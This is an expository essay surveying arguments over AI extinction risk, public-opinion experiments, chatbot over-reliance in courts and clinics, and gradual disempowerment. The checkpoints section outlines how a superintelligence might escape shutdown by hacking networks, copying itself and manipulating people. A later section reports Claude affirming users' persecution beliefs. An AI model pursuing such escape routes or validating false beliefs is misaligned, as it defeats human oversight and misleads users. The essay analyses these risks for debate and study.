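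Some later critics make a weaker claim. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions on superintelligence undermine effective governance. A person can accept this argument and still think extinction is possible.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

A harsher complaint is that AI companies benefit from the fear. On the day the extinction statement was released, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. A few weeks later, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. A Scientific American article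 accused corporate laboratories of directing regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Margaret Mitchell similarly said that the pause letter's account of AI benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

O'Sullivan gives the fullest account of how this might work. A company that warns of a dangerous machine also advertises how powerful its products may become. If it then presents itself as the only company responsible enough to build the machine, the warning becomes a reason to give it money and leave it alone, and its rivals' recklessness a reason to go faster. O'Sullivan's main example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes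 that the company dropped its concern for humanity once that concern conflicted with profit.

That episode is evidence about how much restraint to expect from OpenAI, but it does not make the warnings false. Someone who believes the warnings could use it to argue that a company under commercial pressure will not stop at a dangerous point unless forced to.

Many signatories of the extinction statement, including philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic experts, had no obvious commercial motive. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Swoboda and colleagues add that steering debate towards future risks would be a dangerous strategy for a company, because it would probably make politicians and the public more worried about AI and lead to more regulation. Critics can reply that rules for hypothetical future systems cost a company little today, and that strict rules may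 hurt small competitors more than large ones.

Some of the people who dismiss the warnings also have commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, whose president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, also dismissed the warnings as speculative, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google. If a salary from an AI company is a reason to discount warnings, the same applies to reassurances. Lobbying records would be better evidence, because they could show whether the companies that warn of extinction support binding rules when a legislature proposes them.

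### Experiments on what extinction headlines do to public concern

The distraction argument assumes, among other things, that people who read about extinction worry less about present harms, which is easy to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

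One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

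The table shows the estimated effect of the extinction headlines. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Judgement | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
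| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

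The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly. The exception was in the second experiment, where perceived impact fell by 0.42 points, which just missed significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this fall. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4 points for the effect there, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

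In the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm would end humanity. Perhaps they did not take the extinction scenarios literally, or used the scale to express general worry.

These results count against the idea that alarming headlines make readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. The experiments have two main limits, even as evidence about the public. Participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the results do not show the effect of months of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. An extinction story may take the place of one about a wrongful arrest, which readers then never see.

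Funders, legislators and researchers face choices more like the editor's. A foundation can become more worried about both kinds of harm and still move its grants from one to the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals and leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding during 2023, and that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew. This is evidence against an immediate collapse in funding or interest, but it covers only the first months after the two statements. ChatGPT also made every AI topic more prominent, and funding for work on present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. A better test would compare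 the shares of grants, legislative hearings and young researchers' projects devoted to each kind of harm before and after 2023.

### The argument from human frailty

Other critics accept that AI could do enormous harm but place the cause in people. The roboticist Noel Sharkey blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Frailty in this sense includes ignorance, carelessness, greed and malice, in organizations as well as individuals. An engineer may give a system an incomplete goal, a hospital may install an alarm without testing it, and a regulator may favour the industry it oversees. Over-trust is one such frailty. In shortened form, the argument runs:

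1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if human frailty plays a part.
2. The threat can therefore be reduced by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. There are already good reasons to reduce them, whether or not AI threatens extinction.
4. Therefore there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The first premise is hard to refute, partly because it is so broad. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers in different places who each act sensibly but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. A defender of the premise can count the researchers' failure to coordinate as human frailty too. But by that standard, every accident with any technology comes from human frailty, and the premise is no help in deciding what to fix.

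Even if a premise of this kind is true, it may not lead to a remedy. Every house fire needs oxygen, but firefighters cannot remove the oxygen from a city. Some frailties may be just as hard to remove. In the NASA-supported experiments, training about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error. A partial improvement might not be enough if, as Swoboda and colleagues warn, there is no second chance with a superintelligence.

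Critics can answer that nobody has to change human nature. Uber could have left Volvo's automatic brakes switched on, which would have given some protection even with an inattentive operator. A law that keeps AI out of nuclear command works the same way. This is a good reply for dangers that engineers and legislators already understand. But to protect against a system that might hide its intentions, they would first have to know what it might do, and that means studying the takeover scenarios that the critics want to set aside.

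The conclusion is the weakest part, because a government can work on both ordinary failures and takeover scenarios. Critics would have to show that money does more good when spent on ordinary failures. They have a reasonable case, since a hospital that tests its alarms helps patients whatever happens with superintelligence, while research on a machine that nobody has built may prove useless.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) anticipated Kasirzadeh's idea that present harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. It argues that such harms could make other existential risks worse, even without misaligned general intelligence. This argument supports the assumption behind the asymmetry that Richards and colleagues claimed. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the paper as a first step, and it proposes possible mechanisms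 without estimating how likely they are. The pause letter cites the paper, so the letter's proponents evidently saw no conflict between this concern and their own.

### The checkpoints argument

LeCun's confidence that nobody would build a dangerous superintelligence has an older version. The psychologist Steven Pinker imagined an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody could switch off, and gave a simple remedy: "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he did see an existential risk in AI, mainly from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues put the reasoning this way:

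1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several steps. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down.
2. At each step, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Richards and colleagues argue that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They think an AI could do none of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive unless machines could run the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories without help. Robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, so they expected this to take a long time, with many chances to reconsider. An AI that controlled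 weapons could kill on a large scale, but governments could refuse to build weapons that an AI could control. Its effect on the climate depends on data centres that people choose to build.

One of their examples partly undercuts their argument. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to destroy three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this to show that a species does not need superior intelligence to cause extinctions, but it also shows that one form of life can destroy others as a side effect, without competing with or hunting them. Proponents expect a misaligned superintelligence to cause extinction in the same way.

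Swoboda and colleagues think people who rely on the later checkpoints underestimate a superintelligence. It might make money on financial markets, win people over with persuasive messages, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

This is a strong reply to Schmidt but a weaker one to the point about dependence. Money can buy chips only while people are alive to make them, and hacking a power station does not repair its turbines. A system that killed its suppliers too early would soon stop working. But dependence only delays the danger, since companies have commercial reasons to automate that work anyway, and a superintelligence could simply wait or encourage them. Richards and colleagues suggest teaching people to resist manipulation by AI, as employers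 already teach them to recognize fraudulent emails. Such training may not be enough, since a warning did not stop students in the automation-bias experiments from following a faulty aid.

The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. Proponents accept it too, and the pause letter was an attempt to use it. This checkpoint requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either, because new abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, developers understand little about how their models work, and competition gives companies a reason to play down risks. They take the laboratories' failure to pause in 2023 as evidence that companies would not stop when the stakes were higher.

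Critics can dispute that inference. The laboratories may have continued because they did not think the next models were dangerous, and those models did not end humanity. Ignoring what looks like a false alarm does not show that they would ignore a real one. The pause letter said that society had paused other technologies, including human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos. But cloning a person offered companies far less profit than AI does, and a government can recognize a cloned baby more easily than a dangerous model. Without an agreed test for dangerous models, a company can accept Pinker's advice and still deny that it applies to the system it is building.

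## Over-reliance on chatbots in courts, clinics and offices, 2023 to 2026

Critics in 2023 wanted more attention given to harms AI was already causing. Over-reliance on chatbots is one of those harms, and it has since become much easier to measure. Judges now write decisions about it, and researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice in randomized trials. People often accept errors they could have caught, although AI advice also improves many people's work on average.

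### Why fluent text hides errors

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so a false sentence can be as grammatical, detailed and well organized as a true one. Those qualities are some evidence that a human writer knows the subject, because a person who has never read a court decision will struggle to quote from it at length. A chatbot can produce such a quotation instantly, whether or not the decision exists. When it lacks information, a modern chatbot may give a specific answer, unlike Weizenbaum's DOCTOR, which gave vague replies.

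When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and answers with higher probabilities are right more often. These probabilities are a better guide to accuracy than the model's prose, but users normally see only the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information users miss. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

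One of their measures is calibration error. It sorts answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps, giving bigger bands more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right when only 60% are, and gives another 40 answers a 50% chance when half are. The error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. Participants had a much larger error than the models did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated how often the models were right.

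The other measure, the AUC, here shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, little better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Deferring was therefore sensible for these participants, who mostly knew little about the subjects, but they were too confident in the resulting answers. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to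 63% of the time. Newer models do much better on questions of this kind.

### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

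Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of such cases called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes only those in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) put the number at 129 in about May 2025. By late December it was 712, with about 90% of the decisions written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The company blog Vaquill (2026) reports that it reached 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. From late December 2025 to that date, the database grew by about five cases a day.

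These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. Some of the growth must come from wider use of chatbots and from judges who now know what to look for. But the database also omits invented citations that nobody noticed.

Charlotin told AFP that fake citations are convincing because legal citations always follow the same format, which a language model can easily imitate, and because no lawyer knows every past case (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). The only way to find out whether a case exists is to look it up, which usually takes a few minutes, so these errors are among the easiest to catch. Many of the people in the database represented themselves and may not have known how to check, but lawyers don't have that excuse.

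A lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, kept filing invented citations after the judge had warned him. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. When a clerk found invented quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's draft, he asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Like the volunteers who followed a faulty robot, both men kept relying on a system after learning that it made mistakes.

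Most invented citations waste time and cause embarrassment, but they do more damage when the person deciding the case relies on them. Charlotin's database lists a Georgia case in which both the prosecutor and the judge relied on such citations, and the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that did not exist.

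Tools made for lawyers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Many search a legal database first and give the model the documents they find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools still gave false or unsupported information 17% to 33% of the time. The products may have improved since, but a user who believes a specialized tool cannot invent a case is likely to check its output less.

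### Doctors who received wrong advice

The court cases show that over-reliance happens, but measuring the harm from wrong advice requires a trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, chosen at random.

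Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% range 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

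The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that these physicians would have done better alone. Half of the recommendations in the altered group were wrong, which is probably far more than a doctor would meet in practice.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

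| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI product was fictitious, and the suggestions were simple categories, not fluent chatbot text. Even so, the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

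The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's answers, including any mistakes, in one of three forms.

| Form of GPT-4's advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
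|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses were the most likely to accept a wrong first suggestion, even though doctors learn to reason this way and a list might seem to encourage thought. The figures in the last column rest on few cases, because GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the form of the answer. The step-by-step answers were also right more often than the lists. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step answers still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only cases that GPT-4 got right in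 every form or wrong in every form.

### Whether doctors lose skills

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills when a machine did the work for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). These doctors search for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI tool can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they work. The tool is an image-recognition system, but the same worry applies to chatbots.

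Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients at four Polish centres who had a colonoscopy without AI, either in the three months before their centre introduced an AI tool or in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% after. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service.

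Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool was introduced, and that doctors might have found less because they were busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the marks on the screen, and they could presumably reverse that more easily than a loss of skill.

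Losing a skill to a machine matters when the machine can fail or be unavailable, or when a person needs the skill to notice the machine's mistakes. A doctor who supervises an AI tool needs to keep their clinical skills for both reasons. Not every such loss matters. Few sailors can still navigate by the stars, for example, but satellite navigation serves them better.

### Unchecked use at work and at home

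For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The survey does not show how serious the mistakes were, and it is reasonable not to check the facts in a routine email.

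*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 office and professional workers, who gave 936 examples of how they used AI. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. This fits the earlier calculation of accepted errors, which assumed that people check a machine less as they come to trust it. But the workers were describing their own behavior, and confidence may not have caused the difference.

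In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who both worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that might leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In others, users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

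The most common serious problem, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 100,000 such conversations in every 100 million. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could not see what users did afterwards.

The researchers' most worrying result is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Companies have long used such ratings to train chatbots, so a company that tries only to please its users may make over-reliance worse. Among rated conversations, the share with this potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and different people may have been leaving ratings.

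### When people trust AI too little

Some doctors would have done better if they had relied on AI more. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Access made little difference to median scores, which were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only the usual resources. The physicians with access may have ignored good advice. They may also have written worse prompts than the researchers, who had carefully prepared the instructions for GPT-4's solo attempt.

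Later trials have found clearer benefits. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists working with Google's medical model AMIE made fewer errors overall than those working without it. General cardiologists judged that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, but they usually noticed these. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that medical students who used a language model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than unaided students or the model alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and that misleading suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

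### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest idea is to make the model's wording match its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the judgements people had made when the wording fitted the model's internal probability. In those judgements, people's confidence in the model's answers was closer to how often the answers were right, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. The method therefore helps most when users who doubt an answer can look something up or ask an expert.

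*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. The group shown this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9.

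This result is encouraging, although the trial cannot show whether the test score or the traffic light produced it. The researchers had also inserted the errors themselves. Other models may be worse at catching errors that a model makes naturally, because they may make the same ones. The *Flycatcher* lawyer relied on AI review too, and it missed 14 invented cases.

Explanations have a mixed record. Step-by-step reasoning helped Spitzer's radiologists, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Training is not enough either, since the physicians in the Pakistan trial had all received it. The trial does not show how they would have done without it.

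Courts have relied mainly on punishment and rules. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Nobody has measured how well such rules work. The number of cases has kept rising despite the sanctions, but it might have risen faster without them. A program that looks up every citation would depend less on a busy lawyer's diligence, and Charlotin has built one. A diagnosis can't be checked this way because no database can confirm it.

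### From accumulated harm to existential risk

None of these harms comes close to ending humanity. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis tries to connect smaller harms to that outcome, proposing that they could weaken society until a shock destroys it. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, false images and propaganda have polluted public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe official information, and governments too distrustful to cooperate drift into war.

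Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as when a covid-19 outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But societies recovered from covid-19, which supports the objection. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms well enough for the hypothesis to be useful. Kasirzadeh answers that the world is that complex and calls for monitoring to find early warning signs. But until someone specifies those signs, it will be hard to find evidence against the hypothesis.

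*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different route, which needs neither a sudden shock nor a power-seeking AI system. The paper argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A government that relies on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content.

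If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits can ignore its citizens, and a strike has little force when machines can do the strikers' jobs. Households that lose their wages also have less influence over what companies produce. These effects could reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

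In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends. If that loss were permanent, it would fit the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, even though everyone survived.

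The argument for gradual disempowerment does not depend on people over-trusting AI. A company may let an AI system make its decisions because the system is better at them, and a rival that insists on human control may then lose its customers. Invented citations are therefore poor evidence for gradual disempowerment, and ending over-reliance would not prevent it. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest an intermediate stage in which people who rely heavily on AI outcompete those who do not, even if their work no longer reflects their own values. They have not shown that this is happening.

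### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kasirzadeh, and also Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He says their accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse, although in real societies people protest, organize and change laws. He also points out that expectations can change events, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing power to AI could provoke a major conflict long before anyone lost any power.

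The criticism is right that the scenarios include little resistance, but it goes too far. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not coordinate to stop the process because those who resist lose out to those who do not, and because AI could give governments new power over public opinion. The courts' response to invented citations is a small example of the resistance Jedlička expects. It came quickly because judges could see the error and had the power to punish it. A slow loss of influence would be harder to see, and the people with power might benefit from it. Jedlička's alternative, a major social conflict, could itself be a catastrophe.

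Political institutions might also protect people after their labour is no longer needed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of company for AI agents, argues that governments could tax AI systems and redistribute the money, and that humans will keep the power to vote and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes alone would be enough, because governments have never had to respect voters whose work they did not need.

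*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes this doubt precise with a mathematical model. It concludes that bargaining protects people only while an AI's dependence on them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. Economic growth does not help by itself, because an AI that does not care about people has no reason to share the gains with them. It might leave them alone, but not if it wants resources they hold. An important exception in the model is that people would be protected by laws that still bound the AI after they had lost their leverage.

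The model assumes an AI that acts for itself and does not care about people. If AI systems instead reliably do what their owners want, the owners have good reason to stay in charge, and they can use AI advisers to manage their wealth as skilfully as any machine could. The danger would then be a few people holding nearly all the power, rather than humanity losing it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because competition could still push owners to hand over decisions they would rather keep. An owner could resist that pressure by accepting lower profits, but a country that feared a military rival might think it had no choice.

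## What evidence should be required, 2022 to 2026

Nobody can test theories of gradual disempowerment or extinction before these things happen. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing them and how far to restrict the companies that might cause them. One way to decide is to estimate the probability of extinction and weigh it against the downsides of acting. Critics object that these probabilities are guesses. Some proponents answer that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention.

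### The case against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for the critics in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good forecasting record, and that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

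An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, a difference the insurer can tolerate. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as reference classes for extinction by AI, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Extrapolating from deaths caused by today's AI would probably give a very low risk, but only for current technology, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

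A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can estimate from them how often huge ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that general intelligence needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less well supported, and it can't be used to predict whether people could control the resulting AI.

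A forecaster's success at predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction. A record is also very little help in judging how well someone estimates the probability of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first would need to make about 100 million predictions to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, the number would be about 100,000 under either rule, by a rough calculation, which is still far more than anyone will make.

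Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of existential risk from AI are too high. People who already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting, and one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low. They think a state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits people's freedom, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates.

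Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong argument against treating a 5% or 10% estimate of existential risk as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is low. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that claim has no reference class or forecasting record to support it either. A reader was therefore right to reply under their essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response from an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let others track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test scores, but not for extinction.

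### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A hospital emergency room, for example, accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill. Price thought *Nature* had overlooked this principle in its editorial against talk of an AI doomsday.

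His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its January 1986 launch, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their own engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100.

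The comparison has limits, some of which Price acknowledges. The engineers had designed the rockets they were worried about, whereas AI researchers are warning about systems that do not exist yet. Price takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. But airlines make so many flights that this rate still means several serious accidents a year. The AI equivalent of a single flight is unclear, and could be one model, one year or the whole century.

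Price also mentions criminal courts, where the prosecution has to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Critics could use the same example, because a ban on releasing a model also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Both sides can therefore accept that the burden of proof should depend on how bad a mistake would be, but they disagree about whether it is worse to ignore a real danger or to restrict a useful technology because of a false one. Price's principle is about which dangers to take seriously, so someone could accept it and fund research on a remote possibility, yet still demand stronger evidence before halting development.

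### An expected-loss calculation

The standard way to combine a probability with the size of a loss is to multiply them. For a policy meant to reduce the risk of extinction,

expected benefit = probability of extinction × share of the risk removed × value of what would be lost

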